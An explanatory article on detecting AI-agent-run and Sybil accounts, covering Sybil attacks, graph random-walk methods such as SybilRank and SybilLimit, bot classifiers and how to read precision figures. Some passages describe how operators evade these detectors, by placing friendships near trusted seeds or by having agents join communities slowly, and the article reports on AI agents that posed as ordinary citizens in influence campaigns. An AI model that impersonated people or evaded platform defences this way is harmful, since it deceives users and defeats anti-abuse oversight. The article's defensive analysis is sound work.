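# Detecting AI agents behind human-looking accounts: Sybil graph methods, bot classifiers and how they are evaded

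## Sybil attacks, agent-run accounts and what a detector has to find

In a Sybil attack, one operator runs many accounts, called Sybil accounts, on a shared system such as a social network, a review site or a blockchain, and presents them as separate people. The operator can then collect many people's share of whatever the system allots per person, such as votes, star ratings or tokens in a giveaway, and can make one person's activity look like a crowd's. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a patient with sixteen personalities.

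An operator who wanted a thousand convincing fake accounts used to need staff, or had to settle for scripts that posted the same few lines. Operators can now use AI agents, which are programs built on language models that choose and carry out actions over time without a person directing each one. An agent-run account looks human, but an agent decides what to post and posts it. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes hundreds of agents that opened their own accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. In the Iranian campaign, the accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities, and nearly 80,000 people followed them.

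Nobody knows how common agent-run accounts are. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts on X for each of China and Russia in every year from 2024 to 2026, with no major rise, and concludes that the operators are probably not using AI to make new ones. The count covers only accounts that the firm recognised as inauthentic, so it is weak evidence about those that escaped notice.

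### Why nobody can guarantee that two accounts are two people

The problem is older than language models. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguished an entity (the person or machine) from an identity (the name under which it appears to others). Members of a network see only identities. To check whether two identities belong to different entities, a member can ask a trusted agency that certifies them, run a test, or rely on other members to vouch for them. Douceur showed that neither testing nor vouching is enough without the agency.

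A test has to require something that one entity could not do for two identities at once. Douceur considered tests of three resources: communication, storage and computation. To test communication, the system accepts only replies that arrive within a short window. To test storage, it makes each identity store a large block of unique, incompressible data and produce excerpts on demand. To test computation, it gives each identity a fresh puzzle to solve. In every case, an attacker with n times the resources of the weakest member the system is willing to admit can still pass as n identities. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old laptop, an attacker with five hundred times that computing power gets five hundred identities.

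Even that limit holds only if all the identities take the test at the same time. An attacker who can take the tests one after another can reuse the same machine for each, so there is no limit on the number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data, but they permanently occupy most of every honest member's disk.

Vouching fails in a similar way. If a system admits any newcomer vouched for by *q* existing members, an attacker who gets *q* identities past the tests can use them to vouch for any number of others. If the honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can show a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that makes 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest members. Douceur concluded that a system could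 prevent all this only if its members had nearly equal resources, all ran their tests simultaneously, and set the vouching threshold higher than the number of failures in the whole system. He thought none of these conditions was realistic at large scale.

A company that runs a social network is a central authority. Yu's *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011) explains that such an authority helps against Sybil attacks only if it can tie accounts to actual human beings, which requires private information such as credit card numbers. The usual substitutes are cheap to get around or hard on innocent users. When Yu wrote, solutions to 1,000 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, cost a few dollars, and a limit of one account per internet address locks out people who share a connection. Proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a unique living person without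 necessarily revealing who, is an attempt to supply an authority that can tie accounts to people.

### Friendship as the scarce resource

Attackers can buy computing power and internet addresses, so researchers looked for something harder to buy and settled on other people's trust. They work with a social graph, in which accounts are points (nodes) and their friendships, follows or interactions are lines (edges). In this literature, an honest account is any account that is not a Sybil, and the honest region is all honest accounts and the links among them. A link between a Sybil account and an honest one is an attack edge.

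Suppose a neighbourhood gardening group has eight members, with fourteen friendships among them. An operator sets up five AI agents that pose as gardeners, each with a name and a photograph. The five befriend one another, which adds ten links, and one real gardener accepts a friend request from one of them. The graph now has 13 nodes and 25 edges. Only the link between the real gardener and the agent is an attack edge. If the operator adds another 95 personas, the Sybil side can have up to 4,950 internal links, but there is still only one attack edge until a real gardener accepts another request.

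Yu measures this by dividing the number of links that must be cut by the number of accounts the cut would separate. In the example, the ratio drops from one link per five accounts to one per hundred. If real communities seldom have so few links to the rest of a network for their size, the drop reveals the operator. SybilRank relies on the same pattern, ranking accounts by how readily short random walks from trusted users reach them.

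The number of attack edges depends on what counts as an edge. In Yu's model, an edge is a real-world trust relation between two people, such as colleagues or relatives, who confirm it outside the system. Each real acquaintance gives an attacker one link, however many identities the attacker invents. A friend request on a platform is much weaker. Ben can accept all five tomato growers because, as far as he knows, they are five different strangers, and this creates five attack edges. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, argue that graph position is still harder to fake than a profile, because the person who receives a request decides whether to connect. They also cite a large study of the Chinese network Renren in which fake accounts were often part of real communities.

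### Three questions and four cases

Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan say openly that they use "fake" for bots, Sybils and deceptive accounts alike. This is convenient for a survey, but it merges three questions that matter when deciding what to do about an account: whether one operator runs many accounts, whether software runs this account, and whether the account misleads people about who is behind it. These questions can have different answers, as four cases show.

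| Case | One operator, many accounts? | Automated? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person whose only account is run by an undisclosed agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| A troll farm with human staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| A single bot that carries a bot label | No | Yes | No |
| A thousand agent personas under one operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The person with one undisclosed agent is not a Sybil attacker. A perfect Sybil detector would let the account through, and the account is "honest" in the technical sense, although anyone who thinks they are chatting with its owner is mistaken. The "yes" under automation is also a simplification, because owners can steer an agent a little or a lot. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, sorts authors into autonomous and human-influenced, and finds several topics with no autonomous authors.

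A troll farm is an organisation that pays people to post under invented names. ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook* mentions two that Meta removed, one in Malaysia aimed at a domestic audience and one in Russia aimed at the global debate about the war in Ukraine. In October 2026 X introduced a liveness check, which tests whether humans run suspect profiles, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). A person runs every troll farm account, and confirming that a person is present does not by itself reveal how many other accounts that person runs.

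A labelled bot that posts earthquake warnings is fully automated but deceives nobody, so flagging it should not count as a success for a detector. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) notes more generally that bots are neither good nor bad in themselves. However, a label does not show how many accounts the same person runs. Moltbook presents its participants as AI agents, but an investigation by the security firm Wiz, cited in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents. Counting each agent as an independent voice would therefore overstate the number of people involved by a factor of about 88.

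The thousand personas resemble a real case. A US security official told The New York Times that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, had used agents to create thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election, with some posts supporting Prime Minister Netanyahu and others opposing him. According to The Jerusalem Post's September 2026 summary of the *NYT* report, the firm's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents for defensive research, but only about 1,000 worked. He denies that the firm runs influence campaigns. In both versions, one operator used agents to run many accounts that appeared to belong to unrelated people.

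No single family of methods covers all three questions. Bot classifiers address automation. They are models trained to label an account as automated or human from its profile, text or behaviour. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), for example, runs two detectors of AI-written text over all of a user's posts and feeds the average, spread and extremes of the scores into its classifier. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) uses timing to pick out agents that run on a schedule. It measures how much the logarithms of the gaps between an account's posts vary. An agent on a timer produces nearly identical gaps whether it posts hourly or daily, while a person posts in bursts separated by pauses. Neither test shows whether the same operator runs many other accounts.

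Coordination detection addresses that missing part by linking accounts whose actions are too similar to be plausibly independent. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) criticizes most existing work for judging whether a single message is AI-generated and ignoring the links between messages. It instead adds up message-level scores across users, time windows and topics. On blockchains, wallet clustering also looks for a common owner. Random-walk ranking addresses the operator question only indirectly, through an account's sparse ties to trusted users, so it gives no reason to flag an account that a well-connected person has quietly handed to an agent. Graph neural networks classify an account by combining its features with those of its neighbours, and what they detect depends on what the training data was labelled for.

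Deception is the hardest of the three to detect automatically, because somebody has to compare what an account claims to be with the facts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as networks of accounts and pages that work together to mislead people with false identities, and Meta enforces its rule against that behaviour regardless of what the accounts post. Meta reports that in its work on scams, dormant accounts had no content to classify, so it found the operations through patterns of coordination, structural oddities or tips from partners. Proof of personhood addresses a narrower problem: limiting each person to one credential makes it hard to register a thousand personas, but someone with a single account can still pass the check and then let an agent take over.

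### What the detection figures mean

Once a researcher has settled which accounts should count as fake, a detector's decisions fall into four groups: fakes it flags (true positives), fakes it misses (false negatives), honest accounts it flags (false positives) and honest accounts it leaves alone (true negatives). "Fake" here stands for whatever the detector is after. The common measures are ratios of these counts:

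- Precision = true positives ÷ all flagged accounts. It is the share of flagged accounts that are truly fake.
- Recall = true positives ÷ all fake accounts. It is the share of fakes that the detector catches.
- False positive rate = false positives ÷ all honest accounts.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more fakes. AUC measures how well the scores separate honest accounts from fake ones without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random honest account above a random fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If a detector gives three honest accounts trust scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and two fakes 0.2 and 0.6, it ranks five of the six honest-fake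 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Precision depends heavily on how rare fake accounts are, while AUC, recall and the false positive rate do not. For example, if agents run 20,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts and people run the rest, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 18,000 agent accounts and 49,000 human ones, a precision of about 27%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
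|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-run | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Run by people | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 18,000 ÷ 67,000, or about 27%, so nearly three of every four flagged accounts belong to people. On a test set with equal numbers of agents and people, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%, so precision on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to precision on a live platform. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because this detector classifies about 94.9% of accounts correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify about 98% correctly.

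Even perfect recall would raise precision only to 29%. To reach 90% precision at the original recall, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.2%. A second test on the 67,000 flagged accounts can achieve much of that reduction if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would leave 16,200 agents and 2,450 people flagged, a precision of about 87%, but the two tests together would miss 3,800 agents. If both tests measure posting rhythm, however, a person with unusually regular habits is likely to be flagged by both.

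The tolerable error rate depends on what happens to flagged accounts. Yu thought most applications could easily tolerate a false positive rate of around 20%. That is reasonable for the backup network in his example, where each user merely declines to store files with a fifth of the honest members. On the platform above, the same rate would flag 196,000 people. Suspending them would be a disaster, and asking them to pass one more check would be milder but still cause a great deal of annoyance.

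These calculations also assume that researchers know which accounts are fake, and often they do not. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe a dataset in which accounts deleted after a certain period were labeled fake and the surviving ones real. Under that rule, an agent-run account that has escaped the platform's detection for years is labeled real, and a detector's correct identification of it is counted as a false positive.

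## Ranking accounts by random walks from trusted users

Random-walk methods avoid part of this labelling problem because they need no examples of fake accounts. They start from trust seeds, which are accounts that someone has checked by hand and found honest, and measure how easily a random walk from the seeds reaches every other account. A random walk moves through the social graph by stepping to a randomly chosen neighbour each time. If few links join the honest accounts to the Sybils, a short walk that starts at an honest account will probably end at one too.

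The calculation does not use the content of an account's posts. Putting a fluent AI agent behind a persona therefore helps the operator only if the agent persuades real people to accept links.

### What has to be true of the network

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presented SybilRank, a method for ranking all the accounts on a large platform. SybilRank makes four assumptions, most of which earlier methods also make.

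Links have to be reciprocal, so that each one reflects a decision by both people. Facebook friendships qualify, but follows on X don't, because an operator can follow a million people without asking any of them.

The honest region has to be well connected. Researchers measure this by its mixing time, the number of steps after which a random walk's position barely depends on where it began. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues found that walks on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and the bibliography DBLP, with networks of up to nearly a million people, were well mixed after 10 to 20 steps. Later work, cited by Liu, Gao and colleagues in *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses*, found longer mixing times than the designers had expected, because real networks contain many small communities. *SoK*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, likewise describes the honest region as tightly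 knit communities that are loosely connected to each other.

Methods that treat a shortage of links as a warning sign can mistake real communities for Sybil regions. If the people in a remote village mostly befriend one another, they can look much like a Sybil region when the trusted user is in Madrid. *An Analysis of Social Network-based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath et al., 2010) concluded that the existing schemes, despite their differences, worked by detecting the local community around a trusted node.

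Random-walk ranking requires attack edges to be few. Cao and colleagues argued that an operator who makes and maintains fake accounts cheaply and in bulk cannot befriend many real users with them. Their argument depends on the operator's costs as much as on real users' caution, and AI agents weaken it because an agent can hold a separate conversation with every person it approaches.

Alvisi and colleagues tested how many attack edges it takes to hide a group of Sybils. They took a Facebook network of 63,392 people from New Orleans, attached an exact copy to represent the Sybils, and joined the two with varying numbers of attack edges. They estimated the conductance of the combined graph. A group's conductance is the number of links leaving it divided by the sum of its members' link counts. A graph's conductance is the lowest value for any group holding at most half the links. With 8,119 attack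 edges, the estimate fell from 0.020 to 0.005, a drop that a detector could use. With 81,434, or about 1.3 per Sybil, it was back at 0.020. Other properties of the network were even easier to fake. For example, a copy of the honest network has the same distribution of friend counts even with no attack edges.

Finally, the seeds have to be honest. If an operator copies the honest network link for link, no calculation on the graph alone can show which half is real. Danezis and Mittal (2009) point out in *SybilInfer* that knowing one honest account is enough to tell the halves apart. Cao and colleagues expected platforms to find such accounts easily by inspecting a few users, but an inspector today might mistake a carefully maintained agent-run account for an honest one.

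### Accepting accounts whose walks meet

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) addresses peer-to-peer systems, where no company sees the whole graph and each member has to decide alone whom to accept. A member and a newcomer each send one route through the graph along each of their links. The member accepts the newcomer if the newcomer's routes cross enough of the member's.

A route is a random walk in which each member fixes in advance, at random, which link a route will leave by for each link it can arrive by. Two routes that pass along the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. If an operator has only one attack edge, every route from the Sybils into the honest region must cross it, and all of them then follow the same path. They can differ only in how many steps they have left. With routes of length *w*, there are at most *w* possibilities,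 and the protocol accepts at most one account for each, however many Sybils the operator creates.

The route length *w* has to be large so that routes from two honest users will meet. In a simulated network of a million people, this took about 2,000 steps, so each attack edge let in nearly 2,000 Sybils.

Its successor, SybilLimit, brings that down to about 10. Members send out many short walks instead of a few long ones and compare only the last link of each. They need surprisingly few walks because of the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs. Similarly, if the honest region has a million links and two members each hold 1,000 of them picked at random, there are a million pairs to compare and about a 63% chance of at least one match. With 2,000 links each, the chance is about 98%. The number of walks therefore only needs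 to grow with the square root of the number of links.

A walk needs to be only as long as the mixing time for its last link to be nearly random, and walks that short seldom cross into the Sybil region. Yu shows that a walk of *w* steps from a randomly chosen honest account crosses an attack edge with probability at most *gw*/*n*, where *g* is the number of attack edges and *n* the number of honest accounts. With a million honest accounts, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, the bound is 2%. This is an average over honest accounts, and the probability is much higher for people whose friends are mostly Sybils. Because a few walks do end in the Sybil region, where the operator can fake any match, SybilLimit also caps how many newcomers each of a member's last links can admit.

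Yu and colleagues calculated that an attacker who wanted to outnumber a million honest members would need about 500 attack edges under SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit. There is little room to improve on SybilLimit because, as Yu explains, an attacker can always add a few Sybils per attack edge while keeping the network's mixing time normal, and no method that relies on mixing time can detect them.

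Some live systems also rely on members vouching for each other. Cryptocurrencies based on the Duniter software, which pay a kind of universal basic income, admit members through a "Web of Trust" whose growth must follow graph rules, time limits and a licence. Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, studied a simplified version of the graph rules and found that they cannot in general prevent huge attacks, but can prevent large ones in a real currency with thousands of users.

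SybilInfer uses random walks to estimate the probability that each account is honest. Danezis and Mittal assume that the whole graph is visible and that one account is known to be honest. They run short walks from every account and record only where each walk starts and ends. Walks that start among honest accounts should mostly end among them, so for any candidate set of honest accounts, they calculate how likely these records would be if the set were right. Bayes' theorem converts this into the probability that the whole set is honest, and sampling many such sets gives a probability for each account. A probability is more useful to a platform than a yes-or-no label. However, Yu notes that Danezis and Mittal did not prove a limit on how many accounts the method mislabels.

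### SybilRank step by step

A platform that can see its whole graph can score every account at once, without needing members to judge one another. SybilRank does this and ranks accounts by trust, so that staff can review the least trusted first. Cao and colleagues chose a ranking over automatic verdicts because they thought such verdicts would produce too many false positives, and that people react very badly when a platform wrongly suspends them.

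The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide a fixed amount of trust, say 1, equally among the seeds. Every other account starts with 0.
2. In each round, let every account split all its trust equally among its neighbours, then add up what it receives. After round *i*, the trust of account *v* is Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u), where the sum runs over *v*'s neighbours *u*, and deg(u) is the number of links *u* has.
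3. Stop after about log *n* rounds, where *n* is now the number of accounts in the whole graph. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 20 rounds for a million accounts.
4. Divide each account's trust by its number of links.
5. Rank the accounts by the result.

Each step only moves trust between accounts, so the total stays the same. If the total is 1, Tᵢ(v) is the probability that a random walk of *i* steps from a randomly chosen seed ends at *v*. The formula gives this probability directly, so the platform doesn't need to simulate any walks. The amount of computation grows slightly faster than the number of accounts. A cluster of 11 rented machines processed an artificial graph of 160 million accounts in under 33 hours.

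### An example with eight accounts

In a small example, four honest accounts, A, B, C and D, are each linked to the other three, and four Sybils, W, X, Y and Z, are linked in the same way. One attack edge joins D to W, so D and W have four links each and the other accounts have three. All the trust starts on A, which has no attack edge. With eight accounts, the process runs for log₂ 8 = 3 rounds.

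| Account | Links | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Score (round 3 ÷ links) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.306 | 0.185 | 0.062 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.252 | 0.063 |
| W (Sybil) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| X, Y and Z (Sybils), each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

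In round 1, A gives a third of its trust to each of B, C and D. In round 2, B and C each split their third three ways, while D splits its third four ways because it also links to W. So A receives 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/12 = 11/36, B and C each receive 1/9 + 1/12 = 7/36, D receives 1/9 + 1/9 = 8/36, and W receives 1/12 = 3/36.

In round 3, A receives a third of B's trust, a third of C's and a quarter of D's, for a total of 7/108 + 7/108 + 6/108 = 20/108, or 0.185. Dividing by A's three links gives 0.062, the lowest honest score. W receives a quarter of D's 8/36, or 0.056, and nothing from the other Sybils, which had no trust to pass on. Dividing by W's four links gives 0.014, which is the highest Sybil score but still less than a quarter of A's.

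Now suppose the operator has three attack edges, B–W, C–X and D–Y. A still has none. B, C and D again hold 1/3 each after round 1, but each now has four links.

- **Round 2:** A receives 3 × 1/12 = 1/4. B, C and D each receive 1/12 from each of the other two, making 1/6. W, X and Y each receive 1/12.
- **Round 3:** A receives 3 × 1/24 = 1/8. B receives 1/12 from A, 1/24 each from C and D, and 1/48 back from W, making 9/48, and C and D do the same. W receives 1/24 from B and 1/48 each from X and Y, making 1/12, as do X and Y. Z receives 3 × 1/48 = 1/16.

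A scores 1/8 ÷ 3 = 0.042, the lowest of the honest accounts, and the others score 0.047. W, X and Y score 1/12 ÷ 4 = 0.021, and Z scores 1/16 ÷ 3 = 0.021. Every honest account still ranks above every Sybil, but the lowest honest score is now only twice the highest Sybil score.

Conductance also rises with more attack edges. With one attack edge, one link leaves the Sybil group and its members' link counts add up to 13, so conductance is 1/13, or 0.077. With three, it is 3/15, or 0.2.

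### Why stopping, dividing and seed placement matter

If the rounds continue, the gap between honest and Sybil scores closes. In the graph with one attack edge, 20 rounds bring the lowest honest score down to 0.041 and the highest Sybil score up to 0.036. Eventually each account's trust becomes proportional to its number of links, so every score approaches the same value, here 1/26, or 0.038, and the ranking is useless. Stopping too soon is also a mistake, because after one round in the example the seed itself has a score of zero, the same as the Sybils. About log *n* rounds is long enough for trust to even out within a well-connected honest region, but too short for it to even out across a few attack edges.

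Dividing by an account's number of links keeps accounts from ranking higher just because they are popular. After three rounds in the first graph, D holds 0.252 and A holds 0.185, but D has one more link, so their scores after division are almost equal, at 0.063 and 0.062. Without the division, honest people with few friends would rank near the bottom, and Sybils could raise their rank by befriending one another.

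Cao and colleagues tested this by raising the number of links that each Sybil had to other Sybils from 4 to 40. They compared SybilRank with EigenTrust, an older method that repeatedly sends walks back to the seeds, runs until the scores settle and does not divide each account's score by its number of links. EigenTrust's ranking got worse as the Sybils became better connected, while SybilRank's improved because the same attack edges made up a smaller share of the Sybils' links. Agents that befriend one another to look popular therefore make their operator's accounts easier for SybilRank to find.

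The seeds' distance from the attack edges also matters. If all the trust starts on D, the account with the single attack edge, then after three rounds the lowest honest score is 0.042 and the highest Sybil score is 0.035. One attack edge on the seed narrows the gap more than three attack edges elsewhere. In a simulation, Cao and colleagues attached 200 attack edges to the honest accounts nearest a seed. Every method they tried did worse the closer those accounts were to the seed, though SybilRank held up best.

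Using many seeds makes such mistakes and attacks less damaging. If a platform has 100 seeds and one is really a Sybil, only 1% of the trust starts with a Sybil. Spreading the seeds out also helps honest users who are poorly connected to any one seed. When Cao and colleagues simulated five sparsely connected honest communities, placing ten seeds in each worked better than placing all fifty in the central one. Over time, though, an attacker can drop some links and make new ones closer to the seeds. Liu and colleagues found that this weakens the methods' guarantees, which assume that the graph doesn't change.

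### What the bound promises

Cao and colleagues proved that if an attacker makes *g* attack edges at random and the honest region mixes quickly, the number of Sybils that SybilRank places above honest accounts is at most a constant times *g* log *n*.

This happens because the total amount of trust stays constant. In the example with one attack edge, each group would hold half the trust in the long run, but after three rounds the honest accounts hold 0.88 and the Sybils 0.12. The honest accounts share their surplus fairly evenly, so they all score above the long-run value. The Sybils together hold less than their long-run share, so an operator can arrange the links among them to give a few more trust only by leaving less for the rest. The proof shows that at most about log *n* Sybils per attack edge can get enough trust to outrank honest accounts.

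The bound does not depend on the number of Sybils, so an operator with ten attack edges who adds another 10,000 personas behind them does not raise the limit on how many can outrank honest accounts. The limit rises in direct proportion to the number of attack edges. The constant is unknown, so the formula does not give an actual count. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, 100 attack edges on a platform with a million accounts would allow about 2,000 highly ranked Sybils. Under the same assumptions, an operator with 1,000 personas, each with one real friend, would have a limit of about 20,000, so the theorem would not guarantee that any of those personas rank low.

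It also matters that the attack edges are random. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites work showing that attacks at the periphery of a network defeat methods based on conductance. Honest accounts there may already have few links to the rest of the network, so having few links is less suspicious.

### The evidence from 2012

The main tests of SybilRank are more than a decade old and predate AI agents. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues sampled 10,000 Facebook users, added 5,000 Sybils that each linked to four others at random, and placed 1,500 attack edges at random. SybilRank's AUC was about 0.70, the best of the methods they compared but poor for an attack with fewer than one attack edge for every three Sybils. SybilInfer's accuracy had already fallen steeply at around 500 attack edges.

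Simulations like this depend on how the researcher joins the Sybils to everyone else. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) criticise the usual practice of testing detection algorithms on artificial graphs in which most links join accounts of the same kind, because many real networks lack this property (*More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*). Later methods have the same problem. SybilWalk, for instance, uses more information by starting from known Sybils as well as known honest accounts, but it still relies on accounts mostly having neighbours of their own kind.

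A test on a real network is therefore stronger evidence. Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, had about 11 million accounts and employed 14 people full-time to deal with suspected fakes. They worked mainly from users' reports, and only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on a snapshot of the network from August 2011, with 1.4 billion links. They first removed the links of accounts with an extremely large number of friends and set aside very recent users, because even genuine new users have few links. They then used an algorithm to find the network's communities and inspected about 100 accounts in the large ones to choose the seeds.

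Inspectors next checked 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking, and all of them were fake. They also sampled 100 accounts from each block of 50,000, moving upwards. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, and Cao and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were. At 350 accounts an hour, staff could check those 200,000 in about 570 hours and find 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through reports would take about 10,300 hours.

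This is a very good result for a platform that has to decide which accounts to inspect. However, it measures precision and covers less than 2% of Tuenti's accounts. Recall is unknown because Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fake accounts confidential. The comparison with user reports is also slightly unfair, since people report accounts for abusive behaviour as well as for being fake.

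The fakes were mostly crude. Most of those detected were spammers, and 80% of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts had no more than ten friends. The fakes also tended to be linked to one another, unlike many in the Renren study, partly because Tuenti was invitation-only and every new user started with a link to their inviter. Inspectors judged whether an account was fake by comparing its photos with its stated age, reading its posts and looking at its friends. A well-run agent account might pass all three checks today.

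Above the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly from about 90% to about 50%, and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues attributed this to fake accounts that had made many links to real users and so ranked among them. Where the share was 10%, an inspector would have had to check about ten accounts to find each fake.

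## What happens when fake accounts gain real friends

Tuenti's hardest cases were fake accounts with many real friends. Alvisi and colleagues calculated how many attack edges, or friendships with real accounts, a group of Sybils needs to stay hidden under each of four properties of a social graph. For conductance, the hardest of the four to fake, the Sybils need about one attack edge each on a real Facebook network, and often fewer on other networks.

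### How many attack edges hide a Sybil region

The tests join an honest network to an exact copy of itself. The copied accounts send friend requests to the originals, favouring popular people, and a fixed share of the requests succeed.

Fake accounts can imitate a realistic distribution of friend counts without any attack edges. The diameter, the number of steps between the two accounts that are furthest apart, is nearly as easy to fake. A single attack edge at most roughly doubles it, and in the New Orleans Facebook network it rose only from 12 to 13 or 14.

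The clustering coefficient measures how many of a person's friends are also friends with one another. Attack edges should lower it, because a stranger seldom knows your other friends, but on the Facebook network even 81,434 attack edges lowered it only from 0.25 to 0.23. Such a small drop would be hard to notice, because genuine networks range from 0.09 for Yahoo! Messenger chats to 0.79 for film actors who have worked together.

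Conductance is much harder to fake. Let φ be the conductance of the honest network and *m* its number of links. Alvisi and colleagues proved that if the Sybil region is at least as well connected internally as the honest one, about φ·*m*·log(1/φ) randomly placed attack edges keep the conductance of the combined graph close to φ. The Facebook network has 63,392 users, 816,886 links and a conductance of about 0.020, so the threshold is 0.020 × 816,886 × ln 50, or roughly 64,000 attack edges, about one for each copied account. The theorem holds only up to constant factors, so this figure is rough.

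Their simulations fit the formula reasonably well. The table shows the formula's result for each of the four networks they attacked, next to the conductance they measured after the attack.

| Network | Honest accounts | Conductance before | Threshold (attack edges) | Threshold per Sybil | After a weak attack | After a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, New Orleans | 63,392 | 0.020 | 64,000 | 1.0 | 0.005 (8,119 edges) | 0.020 (81,434 edges) |
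| DBLP co-authors | 718,115 | 0.016 | 184,000 | 0.26 | 0.006 (27,955 edges) | 0.031 (277,529 edges) |
| Epinions reviewers | 26,588 | 0.020 | 7,800 | 0.29 | 0.005 (957 edges) | 0.027 (10,051 edges) |
| Wikipedia editors | 92,117 | 0.048 | 53,000 | 0.57 | 0.005 (3,618 edges) | 0.053 (36,195 edges) |

On three of the four networks, an operator needs fewer real friends than personas. On the Wikipedia graph, conductance recovered with 36,195 attack edges, well below the formula's threshold, so reaching the threshold is sufficient but not always necessary.

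A short calculation explains the recovery. In the Facebook graph, the Sybils' link counts add up to twice the 816,886 links between Sybils, plus one for each attack edge. Dividing the 8,119 attack edges by that total gives 0.005, the conductance that Alvisi and colleagues measured, so the Sybils had the weakest boundary in the graph. With 81,434 attack edges, the conductance rises to 0.047, and an ordinary community of real people had a weaker boundary, at 0.020. The two are equal at about 33,000 attack edges, or one for every two Sybils. The theorem requires more because it must also rule out every other suspicious way of dividing the graph, such as grouping nearly all the Sybils with a few of their friends.

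### Where the links land

These figures are based on the assumption that attack edges are placed more or less at random. Viswanath and colleagues tested the case where the operator chooses whom to befriend, and found that the position of attack edges can matter more than their number.

They first measured how much communities among honest people hurt detection when attackers don't choose where to link. They started with an artificial network of 512 honest accounts and rewired its links step by step until it had split into two groups of 256 with only five links between them. The rewiring kept the total number of links and each account's friend count the same. At each stage, they attached 256 Sybils with 40 randomly placed links. All four detection schemes they tested got worse as the two groups separated, and ended up close to random guessing.

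In eight real networks, including those of students on Facebook, email users and physicists who write papers together, the schemes' AUC also fell as community structure increased, with a correlation of −0.81.

Viswanath and colleagues then let the Sybils choose targets near the trusted account, without giving them any extra links. On a network of 514 graduate students' Facebook accounts, AUC fell to 0.5 and then well below it as the Sybils chose closer targets. The schemes were now ranking Sybils above honest students, because the Sybils had joined the trusted student's community.

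An operator seldom knows which accounts a platform uses as trusted seeds, but can benefit from joining a community without finding one. An agent can read a group's posts for weeks, answer questions and get to know the regulars before it sends a friend request, which scripts that approach strangers in bulk can't do.

### Whitelisting a neighbourhood

Alvisi and colleagues concluded that classifying every account was the wrong goal. They suggested that an honest user instead whitelist the accounts in their own part of the graph and leave the rest unclassified. This would be enough for someone who needs, say, 500 trustworthy strangers to rate a product and doesn't mind missing millions of others.

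They chose ACL, a method named after its inventors, Andersen, Chung and Lang. It estimates how often a random walk would visit each account if the walk had a small, fixed chance of jumping back to the trusted account at every step. Their experiments used a chance of 1 in 1,000, so the walk goes about 1,000 steps between jumps. ACL then divides each estimate by the account's number of links and ranks the accounts by the result. The user takes as many accounts from the top as they need. The computation required depends on how far down the ranking the user wants to go, not on the size of the whole network.

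The guarantee applies to a single community. If the community has *s* members and random walks inside it mix in τ steps, it must have far fewer than *s*/τ links to the outside. For 2,000 people and a mixing time of 20 steps, that means well under 100 links. Rankings started from most members then place people from the community in almost all of the top 2,000 positions. The guarantee excludes a few members, such as those whose friends are mostly Sybils.

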